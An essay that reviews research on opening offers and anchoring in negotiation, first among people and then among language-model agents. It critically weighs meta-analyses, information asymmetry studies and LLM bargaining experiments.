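They expected anchors to have less effect on people who knew more. The correlation was 0.54 where the anchor was the only prominent price, 0.47 where recipients had another relevant figure, such as their own limit, and 0.38 where they also knew something about the opponent's position. The averages fall in the expected order, but the margins of error overlap, at 0.48 to 0.60 for the least informed group and 0.25 to 0.50 for the most informed. Two of the six results in the most informed group come from Galinsky and Mussweiler's experiments, where recipients were concentrating on the opponent's position, so the comparison mixes the effect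 of knowing more with the effect of concentrating on what one knows.

The evidence on experience is weaker still. Orr and Guthrie report a correlation of 0.37 for experienced negotiators, compared with 0.51 for novices. But they list only two studies of experienced people, with correlations of 0.39 and 0.78, and an average of those can't be as low as 0.37. The 0.78, from a study of mid-level managers, is the highest correlation in their collection. Their data give little reason to think that professionals are safe from anchoring, and the evidence from the German mechanics suggests that they aren't.

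### Asking for more and asking first

Petrowsky and colleagues ran a much larger meta-analysis than Orr and Guthrie's, covering 374 effects from 90 studies with 16,334 participants. They tested whether opening is better than waiting, which Orr and Guthrie had not, and separately tested whether an ambitious first offer is better than a modest one. They also looked at failed negotiations and at how the recipients of first offers felt. In the table, a negative number means a worse result for the side that opened or opened ambitiously.

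| Comparison | Effects | Average | After corrections for publication bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prices of first movers and second movers | 80 | g = 0.42 | −0.13 to 0.32 |
| Size of the first offer and the final price | 53 | r = 0.62 | At least 0.37 |
| Prices after ambitious and moderate first offers | 187 | g = 1.14 | At least 0.32 |
| Deals reached after ambitious first offers | 13 | g = −0.42 | No bias found |
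| Recipients' feelings after ambitious first offers | 41 | g = −0.40 | −0.34 |

A first-mover advantage of 0.42 is worth $4.20 if camera prices have a standard deviation of $10. It also means that a first mover picked at random would do better than a second mover picked at random about 62% of the time, where 50% would mean no advantage. Results varied widely between studies. Petrowsky and colleagues estimate an 80% chance that the true effect in a new study would lie between −0.32 and 1.16, so moving first would sometimes be a disadvantage.

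The correlation of 0.62 means that the size of the first offer statistically accounts for 38% of the variation in final prices. People chose their own first offers in these negotiations, so the correlation doesn't prove that the offers caused the prices. For example, a seller whose minimum price is high may open high and also refuse to sell cheaply.

Experiments that assign the opening offer avoid this problem. In them, ambitious offers beat moderate ones by an average of 1.14 standard deviations (g), but this average depends on how far apart the researchers set the two offers. Petrowsky and colleagues found that each additional percentage point between the offers added about 0.045 to g, so an experiment comparing $1,100 with $1,000 should produce a g of about 0.45. In one comparison between offers of $150,200 and $350,200, g was 17. The average therefore does not show that the size of an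 offer matters almost three times as much as who makes the first offer.

The better reason to trust the effect of an offer's size more than the first-mover advantage is that it holds up better after correcting for publication bias. Journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, so an average of published results tends to be too high. Petrowsky and colleagues applied seven methods for detecting or correcting this bias. The corrected estimates of the effect of size vary, but all stay above zero, although for ambitious versus moderate offers one method's margin of error just reaches zero. The first-mover advantage shrinks to between −0.13 and 0.32, and two of the methods better suited to such varied data put it at −0.03 and 0.10, neither of which is distinguishable from zero.

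Individual studies show the same pattern of larger effects in smaller samples. Galinsky and Mussweiler found first-mover advantages above 1 with 16 to 20 pairs in each condition. Cotter and Henley had more than 300 observations in each of ten rounds of bargaining, and first movers did slightly better in the first round (0.24) and slightly worse in the other nine. Their negotiations covered seven issues, which may have diluted the effect, but publication bias would also produce this pattern.

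Petrowsky and colleagues then registered their hypotheses and ran two large experiments. Every participant received a first offer from the other side, and only its size varied. The experiments therefore provide new evidence that the size of a first offer matters, but they don't test whether making the first offer is better than waiting for one.

When people decide for themselves who opens, it is hard to tell how much the first offer affected the price. Oesch and Galinsky report that negotiators with better alternatives to a deal are more likely to make the first offer, and these negotiators would probably get better prices whoever opened. The recipient's counteroffer can also act as an anchor. In research that Orr and Guthrie cite, the opening offer and the first counteroffer together explained 57.6% of the variation in outcomes.

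Galinsky still advises negotiators to make the first offer unless the other side knows much more than they do. The corrected estimates support the narrower advice that whoever makes the first offer should ask for a lot.

### When there is more than a price to settle

The camera's price is a distributive issue, since every dollar one side gains is a dollar the other loses. Adding a delivery date or a spare lens can make the negotiation integrative. If the buyer cares mainly about speed and the seller mainly about money, both can gain when the buyer pays more for faster delivery. Some issues may be compatible, meaning both sides want the same thing without knowing it.

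An opening offer on several issues can reveal what the opener cares about. If the buyer wants to receive the camera on Friday and learns that the seller wants this too, the buyer can pretend to dislike Fridays and ask for a discount in return for agreeing. In one three-issue experiment in Petrowsky and colleagues' collection, first movers had an advantage of 0.90 when their offers didn't reveal their preferences and a disadvantage of 1.24 when they did. This is a large reversal, though the samples were tiny.

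Across all the price results, the average effect was 1.17 for negotiations with one issue, 0.35 with two and 0.71 with three or more. Only five studies had two issues, so the especially low figure for two may mean little. The correlation between the first offer and the outcome shows most clearly that the effect is weaker when there are more issues. Petrowsky and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between simple and complex negotiations in the advantage of moving first, or in the effect of ambitious offers in controlled experiments.

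Their own experiments support this. In one, 1,052 people played the buyer of a pharmaceutical plant, and the opening offer accounted for 32% of the variation in their final offers. In the other, 1,069 people negotiated over several issues in the sale of a café, and the opening offer accounted for 18%. The losses in goodwill and expected deals also looked smaller in the café sale, but those differences could be due to chance.

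### What recipients felt

In the plant experiment, the buyers could pay at most $25 million. A simulated seller opened at $21, $26, $31 or $36 million and rejected anything lower, and each buyer could make up to four counteroffers. Higher openings drew higher counteroffers, but they also made the buyers expect more failed negotiations and see less basis for a good relationship.

Counteroffers rose partly because a buyer who can have the plant for $21 million has no reason to offer $24 million, whereas a buyer facing a demand for $36 million might. This can't explain differences in counteroffers among the three higher openings, which were all above the buyers' limit.

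After the bargaining, Petrowsky and colleagues asked participants about eight possible reasons for their reactions. Anger was the most important reason for the harmful effects, accounting for 42% of what the measured reasons could explain about expected deals in the plant sale and 52% in the café sale. The figures for the relationship were similar. Finding the seller unpleasant came next in the café sale. Because the questions came after the outcomes, the answers can't establish whether the anger or the outcomes came first, but it is plausible that an outrageous price makes people angry and that angry people walk away.

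The results gave less support to selective accessibility, although Petrowsky and colleagues write in their abstract that it drove the effect of larger first offers on counteroffers. People who thought more about the plant's benefits made higher counteroffers, but higher first offers led people to report thinking about those benefits less, the opposite of what the theory predicts. People who received higher offers also felt they had adjusted further from them. The clearest helpful effect of a high first offer was that it made the seller seem more powerful.

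This doesn't refute the theory, because people may not know what influenced their judgement, as the estate agents' denials suggest. Petrowsky and colleagues also speculate that anger stopped buyers from dwelling on the plant's merits. Only 11 of the 90 studies in their meta-analysis measured any psychological mechanism, so there is far better evidence that an opening offer moves the counteroffer than there is about why it does.

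According to Oesch and Galinsky, negotiators who open with ambitious offers get better prices but feel worse about them, because they see every concession as a loss. Openers are also dissatisfied when their offer is accepted at once, because they wonder whether a higher one would have worked.

### Bazerman's objection

Galinsky advised negotiators to open aggressively but not absurdly, and wrote that people exaggerate the danger of driving the other side away. The Program on Negotiation's *When to Make the First Offer in Negotiations* describes an objection from Max Bazerman of Harvard Business School that researchers have sometimes left out negotiations that ended in an impasse, which makes aggressive first offers look more effective than they are because the lost deals aren't counted. Bazerman adds that participants in experiments may be more eager to agree than people in real negotiations.

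Petrowsky and colleagues measured impasses separately and found that ambitious first offers cause more of them. But this evidence consists of 13 effects from seven studies, all of negotiations over a single issue, and their price results cover only negotiations that produced a price or a counteroffer. They did not combine the impasse and price results into an average gain that counts impasses as zero. Their own experiments can't supply that average, because they relied mainly on how likely participants thought an impasse was, and the simulated seller never made a concession.

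A rough calculation shows that whether an ambitious opening earns the seller more on average depends partly on how often a moderate one fails. By a standard conversion, an effect of −0.42 slightly more than doubles the odds of an impasse. Suppose a moderate opening sells the camera for $85, a gain of $25 for the seller, and fails 10% of the time. An ambitious opening would then fail about 19% of the time, and would have to sell the camera for at least $88 to match the moderate opening's average gain. If the moderate opening failed 30% of the time, the ambitious one would fail about 48% of the time and would need a price of almost $94.

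Aggressive openings are therefore likely to help when nearly everyone reaches a deal, but not when many negotiations fail anyway. This makes Bazerman's point about eager participants more serious, because 366 of the 374 effects come from written scenarios, laboratory experiments or classroom exercises, where participants often have little reason to walk away. If impasses are more common outside these settings, the same opening offer will produce worse results there.

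An extreme first offer can make a deal easier to reach if a large concession follows. In a study that Orr and Guthrie describe, people imagined a dispute over a defective car and received a final settlement offer of $12,000. They were more likely to accept it if the seller had opened at $2,000 than at $10,000, because $12,000 looked generous next to $2,000.

A first offer can also damage the opener's reputation, which the price of a single deal doesn't reflect. *Winning a battle but losing the war* (2014) argues that people who hear of a negotiator's anchoring tactics may bargain harder and cooperate less with them, turning short-term gains into long-term losses. The paper cites a 2002 study by Tinsley and colleagues in which more experienced negotiators made larger profits, but not when they had a reputation for claiming as much as they could for themselves.

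## How information changes the outcome when people negotiate

A first offer anchors the other side, but it also gives them information. Suppose the camera's seller, who would take $60, doesn't know that the buyer would pay $110 and opens at $80. The buyer can accept and get $30 of the $50 surplus. If the buyer haggles instead, the seller has set a low anchor. The offer also helps the buyer estimate the seller's limit. A buyer who believes that sellers usually open about a third above their limits will guess that this one would take $60, and will push for a price close to that.

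Both effects hurt this seller, but they can also help. If the seller had opened at $130, the same buyer would have guessed a limit of about $98 and made a higher counteroffer, as an anchored buyer would. It is therefore hard to tell in ordinary negotiations whether people are anchored or are drawing sensible conclusions from the offer.

In *Adversarial anchoring in bargaining*, De Haan and Linde (2022) tried to separate the two. A producer made a take-it-or-leave-it offer to a retailer. The producer's cost was between 200 and 600 points, the retailer could resell the good for between 600 and 1,100, and each knew only their own figure. Before naming a price, most producers had to say whether it would be above or below a given number. For some producers the number was random. For others it was chosen by the retailer or by the retailer's business partner, who shared the profit but only sometimes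 knew the resale price. Producers who treated the number as a clue should have reacted most when the person choosing it knew the resale price.

Raising a random number by 100 points raised the producer's price by about 22 points. When a person chose the number, the effect was 31 to 43 points, but these differences could be due to chance. It made no clear difference whether that person knew the resale price. The numbers had no significant correlation with the resale price, so producers could learn little from them. Retailers earned no more when they or their partner could choose the number, which suggests that people don't automatically know how to use an anchor.

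This is good evidence that anchoring works even when the number comes from an opponent. It is weaker evidence that first offers reveal nothing, because only about 30 producers saw each kind of number. The number was also not an offer anyone could accept, whereas the camera's buyer can accept $80.

### When only one side knows what the good is worth

In *When your anchor sinks your boat*, Maaravi and Levy (2017) studied negotiations in which one side knew the market value and the other knew nothing about it. In the first experiment, 130 Americans recruited online imagined either that they had inherited a small sculpture of a duck or that they were antique dealers who wanted to buy it. Everyone saw a photograph of the sculpture, but only the dealers learned that Sotheby's had valued the piece at $350,000 to $500,000. Each person then made an opening offer, and no bargaining followed.

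In the next, less extreme scenario, a business traveller in Namibia wants a taxi driver to wait during a two-hour meeting, and only the driver knows that the going rate is about $1.50 an hour. Maaravi and Levy first collected opening offers from 62 Israelis. They then had 43 pairs of students negotiate for up to ten minutes, and every pair reached a deal. The traveller made the first offer in about half the pairs and the driver in the rest.

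| Average | Uninformed side opens | Informed side opens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sculpture, opening offer | $324 (owner) | $236,632 (dealer) |
| Taxi, opening offer without bargaining | $25.40 (traveller) | $4.86 (driver) |
| Taxi, opening offer with bargaining | $45.07 (traveller) | $14.02 (driver) |
| Taxi, final price | $49.50 | $11.36 |

Each side did better when the other made the first offer. The traveller paid $38 less on average when the driver went first, and the driver earned more than four times as much when the traveller did. The average final price was higher than the travellers' average opening offer, so some drivers must have turned down a generous offer and asked for more.

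Prices varied widely, with a standard deviation of $55 when the traveller opened, so the true difference could be much smaller or larger than $38, though it is unlikely to be zero. First offers still anchored final prices, since the correlation between the two was 0.93, but the openers had chosen anchors that were bad for themselves, which Petrowsky and colleagues call mis-anchoring.

Not knowing the other side's limit is a much smaller handicap than not knowing the rough scale of prices. A camera seller who knows that buyers' limits lie between $60 and $140 can open at $130 and come down. The usual advice to open ambitiously would not have helped an owner who thought the duck sculpture might be worth a few hundred dollars, because even ten times the average request would have been less than 1% of the low estimate.

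Looking up the market price doesn't always help. An article from Columbia Business School describes an exercise in which the seller of a 1970 Ford Thunderbird would feel lucky to get $300. The buyer is a classic-car enthusiast who wants it for parts that would cost at least $2,000 if bought separately. The seller wouldn't find this in a used-car price guide, but could learn it by asking why the buyer is interested in the car.

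### Why informed people open so close to the true value

The informed side should be able to exploit the other's ignorance no matter who makes the first offer. A driver who realised how little the traveller knew could have asked for $60. But the drivers who made the first offer asked for $14 on average, and the dealers offered more than 700 times what the owners would have requested. Maaravi and Levy think the drivers and dealers were anchored by their own knowledge of the normal price.

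A related explanation is the curse of knowledge. Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, found that people could not ignore what they knew even when it was in their interest to do so. This conflicts with the usual assumption in economic models that a better-informed person can work out what a less-informed person would think. Market forces reduced the error found in individual judgements by about half.

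Suppose the camera's shutter sticks in cold weather. A buyer who didn't know this would pay up to $110, but one who did would pay only $70. The fault seems obvious to the seller, who has missed a dozen photographs because of it. The seller therefore expects buyers to be suspicious and asks $85. The buyer still overpays, but by $15 instead of as much as $40.

People don't seem to notice when extra information hurts them. In experiments reported in *Misperceiving the value of information in predicting the performance of others* (Loewenstein, Moore and Weber, 2006), participants predicted how well uninformed people would do at a task. The participants valued extra information even when it made their predictions worse and reduced their earnings.

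The curse is only one possible explanation for the taxi and sculpture results. Maaravi and Levy classify their informed participants as not knowing whether the other side knew the value. A dealer in that position has good reason not to offer $300, because the owner might have already called Sotheby's and would then walk out. Some participants may also have thought it wrong to cheat an heir out of a fortune, especially in an imaginary sale where they had nothing to gain.

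### Who should open and who should wait

Maaravi and Levy turned their argument into advice for six situations:

| Do you know the market value? | Does the other side know it? | Advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | Open |
| Yes | No | Wait |
| Yes | You can't tell | Wait |
| No | Yes | Wait |
| No | No | Open |
| No | You can't tell | Wait |

Their own experiments cover only the third and fourth rows. The first row is based on earlier research, in which both sides usually had some idea of the price, and the other three rows are predictions.

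I doubt the second row holds in general. Waiting paid off for the informed side because the other side's mistakes happened to be in its favour, with the owners guessing far too low and the travellers far too high. If an heir believed that an ordinary wooden duck was worth $1 million, a dealer who waited would have to bargain down from that anchor. Waiting is good advice for an expert buyer when amateurs tend to underestimate what they own. Pawnbrokers' customers may do so, and Adam Galinsky, quoted by Columbia Business School, says that most pawnbrokers in one study let the customer make the first offer.

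Whether people prefer to make the first offer depends on what they have learned. In Maaravi and Levy's survey, 64% of 42 first-year students preferred to let the other side go first, while 59% of 118 second-year students, who had studied behavioural economics, preferred to go first themselves. In interviews with 49 professional negotiators, summarised in Reichman University's *The First Move in Negotiations* (2026), 43% generally preferred to wait, 23% preferred to go first and about a third said it depended. Those who waited often wanted to learn what the other side expected before committing. The interviews don't show whether waiting earned them more.

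According to Reichman University's *Once and for All* (2024), Maaravi, Levy and Ben Heller proposed in 2023 that three factors decide who should make the first offer: information, power and strategy. This qualifies their earlier advice, because what a negotiator knows no longer settles the question by itself. Program on Negotiation's *Power and Negotiation* reports their finding that relative power affects negotiators' first offers. But Galinsky describes research in which negotiators in a much weaker position still gained by opening, so a lack of power is not necessarily a reason to wait.

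### Revealing what matters most

A negotiator who makes the first offer can reveal too much when there is more than a price to settle, even if they know the market perfectly. David Loschelder and colleagues tested this in *The first-mover disadvantage* (2014). MBA students negotiated the sale of a pharmaceutical plant, including its price and transfer date, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *When to Make the First Move*. In some pairs, the seller wanted a late transfer and the buyer an early one. In others, both would profit from a late transfer, but neither knew that the other would.

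Openers did better than recipients when their offers covered only issues on which the two sides disagreed. Openers who revealed that they wanted the same date as the other side did worse. In a second experiment, this disadvantage was smaller when the recipient had a cooperative character, which the researchers measured with separate games.

Loschelder and colleagues extended the idea in *The Information-anchoring model of first-offers* (2016). In their model, the anchor pulls the settlement towards the opener's number, while any information about the opener's priorities makes the opener easier to exploit. Suppose the camera's buyer opens at $70 and adds that getting the original lens matters most. The seller has no use for the lens, but pretends to be fond of it and demands another $15. In three experiments, selfish recipients similarly pretended to care about issues that mattered little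 to them so that they could demand something in return for giving way.

Under the model, the effect of making the first offer depends on what the offer reveals and who receives it. If the offer names a price and reveals nothing about priorities, going first should help. If it reveals which issues matter most to the opener, or that both sides want the same thing, going first should hurt when the recipient is self-interested. With a cooperative recipient, the same offer brought no disadvantage. The basic result was the same whether openers revealed their priorities explicitly, implicitly or both.

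In this model, the number of issues matters less than what the opener reveals about them. The experiments don't show how often openers reveal too much, because the researchers controlled what the openers disclosed.

### Learning how much the other side stands to win

In a series of experiments beginning in 1979, the economist Alvin Roth and colleagues studied a different kind of information, the size of the other side's prize. Two players divide 100 lottery tickets, and each ticket gives its holder a 1% chance of winning that player's own cash prize (Roth 1986, *Laboratory Experimentation in Economics*). If they can't agree before time runs out, neither wins anything. Each player can end up with only their prize or nothing, so differences in their attitudes to risk can't affect the bargaining. Nash's theory and others like it therefore predict that the players will split the tickets evenly,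 whatever the prizes are and whether or not the players know them.

In Roth and Malouf's 1979 experiment, players split the tickets almost evenly when each knew only their own prize. When both knew both prizes and one was larger, some pairs still split the tickets evenly, while others gave more to the player with the smaller prize. With prizes of $20 and $5, an even split is worth an average of $10 to one player and $2.50 to the other. Giving the $5 player 80 of the 100 tickets makes the split worth an average of $4 to each.

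*The Role of Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Murnighan, 1982) then varied who knew both prizes. The split depended on whether the $5 player knew. If the $5 player knew both prizes, agreements clustered around two points, 50 tickets each and 80 for the $5 player. Otherwise, they clustered only around the even split, even if the $20 player knew both prizes. This makes sense if players used the information as an argument. The $5 player can point to the other's $20 prize and demand more tickets in the name of fairness, but the $20 player gains nothing by pointing out that the other's prize is only $5.

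Roth and Murnighan also varied whether the players knew what the other had been told. Stanford University's *Nash Bargaining*, a set of lecture slides, gives the share of negotiations that ended in an impasse:

| Who knew both prizes | Both players knew who had been told | Players were unsure what the other knew |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 14% | 8% |
| Only the $20 player | 20% | 17% |
| Only the $5 player | 19% | 33% |
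| Both | 17% | 26% |

The worst case was an informed $5 player facing an uninformed $20 player when neither was sure what the other knew. The $20 player couldn't check the claim that the other player's prize was only $5, and might doubt it. The $5 player couldn't tell whether that doubt was genuine or a bargaining ploy.

In the uncertain conditions, Roth reports that the $5 players' better terms almost exactly offset the extra impasses, so knowing more did not change their average payoff. If they got half the tickets when neither side knew both prizes and 8% of negotiations failed, they would have needed about 69% of the tickets in completed deals to get the same average share when 33% failed. An analysis of completed deals alone would have found a clear advantage for the informed player. When both players knew who had been told, impasses rose only from 14% to 19%, so the same information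 should have been worth more.

Roth first suspected that knowing the prizes gave players more strategies. To test this, he, Malouf and Murnighan stated the prizes in chips and told some players how many chips the other could win, but not what the chips were worth in money. These players could make the same arguments about chips that others had made about dollars. *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining* (Roth and Schoumaker, 1982) reports that they still split the tickets about evenly. Appeals to equal chips did not sway the other player the way appeals to equal money had.

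Roth and Schoumaker suggested that information about money changes what each side expects the other to accept. They tested whether expectations alone could change the result in games where both players knew the prizes were $40 and $10. For the first 15 of 25 games, players unknowingly faced a computer program. The program led one group to expect that the $10 player would get about 80% of the tickets, and another to expect a roughly even split. In the last ten games, players faced each other and could see how their opponent had done in recent games. Players with different expectations went on to get different payoffs, although the rules and prizes were the same.

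### Predictions for other negotiators

Some of these results should hold for any negotiator, human or not. A seller who opens at $80 can't expect to get $110, so a negotiator that doesn't know the rough scale of prices should find out or let the other side open. In most experiments with language-model agents, the agents can't get the scale badly wrong. Erdogan and colleagues, for example, tell both agents that limits lie between 20 and 100, so neither can be wrong about the scale by a factor of 700.

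Revealing priorities to an AI agent instructed to maximise its own payoff should do a negotiator at least as much harm as revealing them to a selfish person, because the agent has been told to act selfishly. This prediction could fail if the agent is reluctant to lie about its own priorities.

The curse of knowledge is harder to predict, because a program might be better than people at separating what it knows from what its opponent knows. One test would be to tell a seller's agent that a good is nearly worthless and that the buyer doesn't know this, then see whether it asks for less than an uninformed seller would.

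Roth's results depend on both sides accepting equal money as a reasonable demand. An AI agent that had picked up human ideas of fairness might concede when its opponent learned its prize, but one that ignored arguments for equal money would not. To tell these agents apart, experimenters would have to inform each side separately, as Roth and Murnighan did, and vary whether the other side knows. Erdogan and colleagues inform one agent without telling the other, which resembles the condition in which people most often failed to agree.

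## How opening prices anchor language-model agents

Ambitious opening offers get people better prices, and the earliest experiments with language-model agents seemed to find the same effect. In 2024, Bianchi and colleagues had copies of GPT-4 play 100 bargaining games on NegotiationArena, a platform they built for such experiments. The seller always made the first offer. The seller's cost ranged from 20 to 40 units of an invented currency, and the buyer's maximum price ranged from 60 to 80. The rank correlation between opening and final prices was 0.716, where 1 would mean that the games fall in the same order by either price. Bianchi and colleagues called this anchoring and listed it among GPT-4's irrational behaviours.

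A correlation this high can arise without any anchoring because, as in the human studies, a seller's limit can affect both its opening price and the final price. Suppose the seller always asked for 30 more than its cost, but the opening price had no effect because the final price was always halfway between the two limits. With limits that vary as they did in this experiment, the rank correlation would still be about 0.70.

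### Newer models and a misleading scale

In *The Illusion of Rationality*, Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two of the strongest models of late 2025. They put both prices on a scale from 0, at the seller's limit, to 1, at the buyer's limit. The rank correlation was 0.78 for Claude and 0.91 for Gemini. They also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Raising it from 0 to 1 increased the correlation from 0.71 to 0.90 for Claude and from 0.90 to 0.92 for Gemini.

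The scale itself creates a correlation, which could explain why these figures are higher than the average of 0.62 that Petrowsky and colleagues found in people. Suppose every seller opened at 50 and every deal closed at 45. With limits of 20 and 60, those prices become 0.75 and 0.625 on the new scale, and with limits of 40 and 80, they become 0.25 and 0.125. Across the full range of limits, the correlation would be about 0.95, even though the opening and closing prices were the same in every deal.

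Ríos and colleagues found that the sellers' opening prices clustered on round numbers, especially 50, whatever the object had cost them. They call this semantic anchoring, meaning that a familiar number pulls the seller's own offer toward it before the buyer has named a price. Every buyer in these games would pay at least 60, so a seller that opens at 50 gives up at least 10 before bargaining starts.

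Ríos and colleagues also conclude that anchoring does not correct itself as models get larger. Their experiment can't establish this, because they report anchoring results for only two models and don't compare a large model with a smaller one from the same family. Their correlations also can't be compared with GPT-4's 0.716, because Bianchi and colleagues calculated that figure from unscaled prices. A better test would keep both limits fixed across games and vary only the opening price.

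### Changing the price and keeping the limits

*LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2025) came closer to this. They had a seller ask either $550 or $520 for the same camera, and in a third run they let the buyer name the first price. The results come from their benchmark, BargainArena. The same table appears in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), their later paper on its successor, AgoraBench, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

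| Buyer | Average price, seller opens at $550 | Average price, seller opens at $520 | Average price, buyer opens | Effect of each extra dollar asked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $444.60 | $432.10 | $422.60 | 42 cents |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | $470.20 | $455.40 | $434.70 | 49 cents |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $481.40 | $476.00 | $485.60 | 18 cents |

All three buyers paid more when the seller asked for more, by 18 to 49 cents for each extra dollar asked. The effect was similar in De Haan and Linde's experiment with people, at the equivalent of 22 to 43 cents. When the buyer made the first offer, two of the models paid less than in either of the other runs, and Gemini 1.5 Flash paid more.

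The evidence is limited, however. Oh and colleagues ran only ten negotiations per pair of models and give no margins of error for these prices. In their published sample prompts, the asking price also appears in the seller's instructions as the camera's selling price, so raising it may have made the seller hold out for more as well as influencing the buyer.

### Telling the seller to anchor

In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) varied the agents' instructions in a larger experiment. They took 161 items from a collection of Craigslist listings, gave the buyer and the seller each a target price, and ran two negotiations per item in each of three conditions. In the first condition, neither agent received advice about anchoring. In the second, they explained the anchoring effect in the seller's prompt and told the seller to open above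 its target. In the third, they also warned the buyer about this tactic and suggested that it focus on its own target, counter with a low offer and ask what justified the price.

Takenami and colleagues report the results as utility scores. The table converts these scores to show where the average final price fell between the buyer's target (0%) and the seller's target (100%).

| Model in both roles | No advice | Seller told to anchor | Buyer also warned |
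| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 73% | 99% | 94% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 56% | 94% | 85% |
| Llama 3 70B | 41% | 85% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 69% | 97% | 83% |

Telling the seller to anchor raised the price by 26 to 44 percent of the gap between what the seller wanted and what the buyer wanted to pay. For one item, an apartment for which the seller wanted $2,550 and the buyer wanted to pay $1,530, 26 percent would be about $265. The warning reduced the increase for every model, but only by about a sixth for GPT-4o and half for Qwen2.5.

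The increases range from about 0.9 to 1.7 standard deviations, compared with an average of 1.14 in the human experiments that Petrowsky and colleagues combined. The comparison is rough, because the gaps between high and ordinary openings may differ from those in the human studies, and because cheap goods inflated the standard deviations here. For example, the targets for one stool were $15 and $13, so one dollar moved the price across half the scale.

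The experiment also made high openings unusually safe. The buyers had a target but no firm limit, and their prompt allowed them to pay more if the item was really good or came with extras. Takenami and colleagues chose this wording to keep negotiations from breaking down. Max Bazerman's complaint that studies of aggressive openings leave out lost deals therefore applies here too. *Startup Contracting and Entrepreneur-Investor Bargaining (Long Version)* (2026) reports a bargaining experiment between entrepreneurs and investors in which more aggressive openings led to better terms but also more failed negotiations.

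It is also unclear how much of the increase came from the opening price itself. A seller that has just read about exploiting a bias might bargain harder throughout. Takenami and colleagues publish three negotiations over the apartment in which GPT-4o plays both sides:

| | No advice | Seller told to anchor | Buyer also warned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seller's opening price | $2,550 | $2,750 | $2,850 |
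| Buyer's first two offers | $1,530, $1,900 | $1,530, $1,900 | $1,530, $1,900 |
| Seller's next price | $2,300 | $2,650 | $2,750 |
| Final price | $2,150 | $2,450 | $2,400 |

The buyer made the same first two offers in every negotiation. The seller's first concession fell from $250 to $100 when the seller was instructed to anchor. In the second and third negotiations, the seller also offered extras such as utilities, so the buyer was getting more for its money. In people, a high opening most clearly affects the recipient's counteroffer, and it had no such effect here, though negotiations over one apartment can't settle whether opening prices anchor language-model agents.

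### Satisfied buyers and careful ones

After each negotiation, Takenami and colleagues gave both agents a 16-question satisfaction survey designed for people. Sellers that anchored scored higher on satisfaction with three of the four models, but not with GPT-4o. Buyers scored hardly any lower even though they paid much more, and some scored slightly higher. GPT-4o buyers' average rating of the negotiation process rose from 5.30 to 5.42 on a seven-point scale. Takenami and colleagues suggest that the buyers saw the seller's concessions as a success.

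People, by contrast, tend to resent ambitious offers, as Petrowsky and colleagues found. If agents don't get angry, a seller could open higher against an agent than against a person without the same risk of a walkout. But the survey is weak evidence that agents don't get angry. When Takenami and colleagues showed GPT-4o the finished dialogues and asked the questions again, the buyers' rating of the process in the condition without advice rose from 5.30 to 5.96, a much larger change than the anchoring had produced.

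They also tested whether reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, are harder to anchor. Without a warning, o1 lost about as much to an anchoring seller as GPT-4o did, a little over a quarter of the distance between the two targets. With a warning, o1 lost 14 percentage points and GPT-4o lost about 22. QwQ, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5, lost 18 points without a warning, compared with about 29 for Qwen2.5, and lost nothing when warned. The results support the paper's conclusion that deliberation reduces anchoring for QwQ, but for o1 only when the buyer was warned.

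Takenami and colleagues add that o1 got a lower price than GPT-4o in 35 of 50 negotiations where both had a warning and faced the same opening price. This doesn't by itself show that o1 resists anchoring better, because o1 also got lower prices from sellers that weren't instructed to anchor.

The buyer's personality made no detectable difference to how much it lost from anchoring. The prompts described each agent with adjectives such as "very friendly" or "a bit nervous", chosen at random to cover the five personality traits psychologists most often measure. For all six models, the correlations between the buyer's traits and its loss were no larger than 0.1.

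Another way to help a buyer is to make it think about the seller's limit, which weakened the effect of first offers on Galinsky and Mussweiler's students. Oh and colleagues did something similar with a prompt that tells the buyer to estimate the seller's cost, as low as is realistic, and to maximise a score. The score adds up three things:

- the buyer's share of the surplus;
- the discount from the seller's opening price, as a fraction of the difference between that price and the seller's cost;
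- how closely the item matches what the buyer wanted.

Oh and colleagues set the weights using the choices of people who compared pairs of negotiations. The prompt changed how the buyers reasoned. A Gemini 1.5 Pro buyer had planned only to "push a little further." With the prompt, it guessed that the seller's cost was close to $400 and calculated what a price of $450 would be worth. When the agents bargained over a single product, the prompt raised GPT-5.1's average score from 1.85 to 2.03 out of 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 1.46 to 1.78.

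Agents that can see the formula used to grade them can be expected to improve somewhat. But the formula rewards discounts from an inflated price, which is a larger problem if the aim is to resist anchors. Suppose the seller's cost is $400 and the final price is $450. The discount part of the score is 0.67 if the seller opened at $550 and 0.83 if it opened at $700, although the buyer pays the same. The prompt seems to make agents better buyers, but Oh and colleagues didn't vary the opening price when they tested it, so nobody knows whether it makes agents harder to anchor.

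### Bias, learning or imitation

A higher opening price could raise the final price without the buyer being biased. The buyer may be drawing a sensible conclusion from the seller's offer, or following a haggling habit the model learned from human writing.

There is good evidence that numbers can bias language models. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) describes experiments in which numbers that weren't directly informative shifted the estimates of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The experiments had no seller whose offer could have contained a clue. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Owusu and Feldman that confidence matters more than accuracy in resisting anchors. Models could resist an anchor when they were confident in a wrong answer, while less confident models remained susceptible even when they were right. If this carries over to bargaining, giving a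 buyer's agent a firm estimate of the camera's value should protect it, even if the estimate is somewhat wrong.

It makes sense to learn from an offer when the side making it has information the other side lacks. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the correlation between the opening and final quantities was 0.91 when the informed buyer opened and weaker when the uninformed seller did. By contrast, the sellers that Ríos and colleagues studied often opened at 50 whatever their cost, so a buyer could learn little about the cost from the offer.

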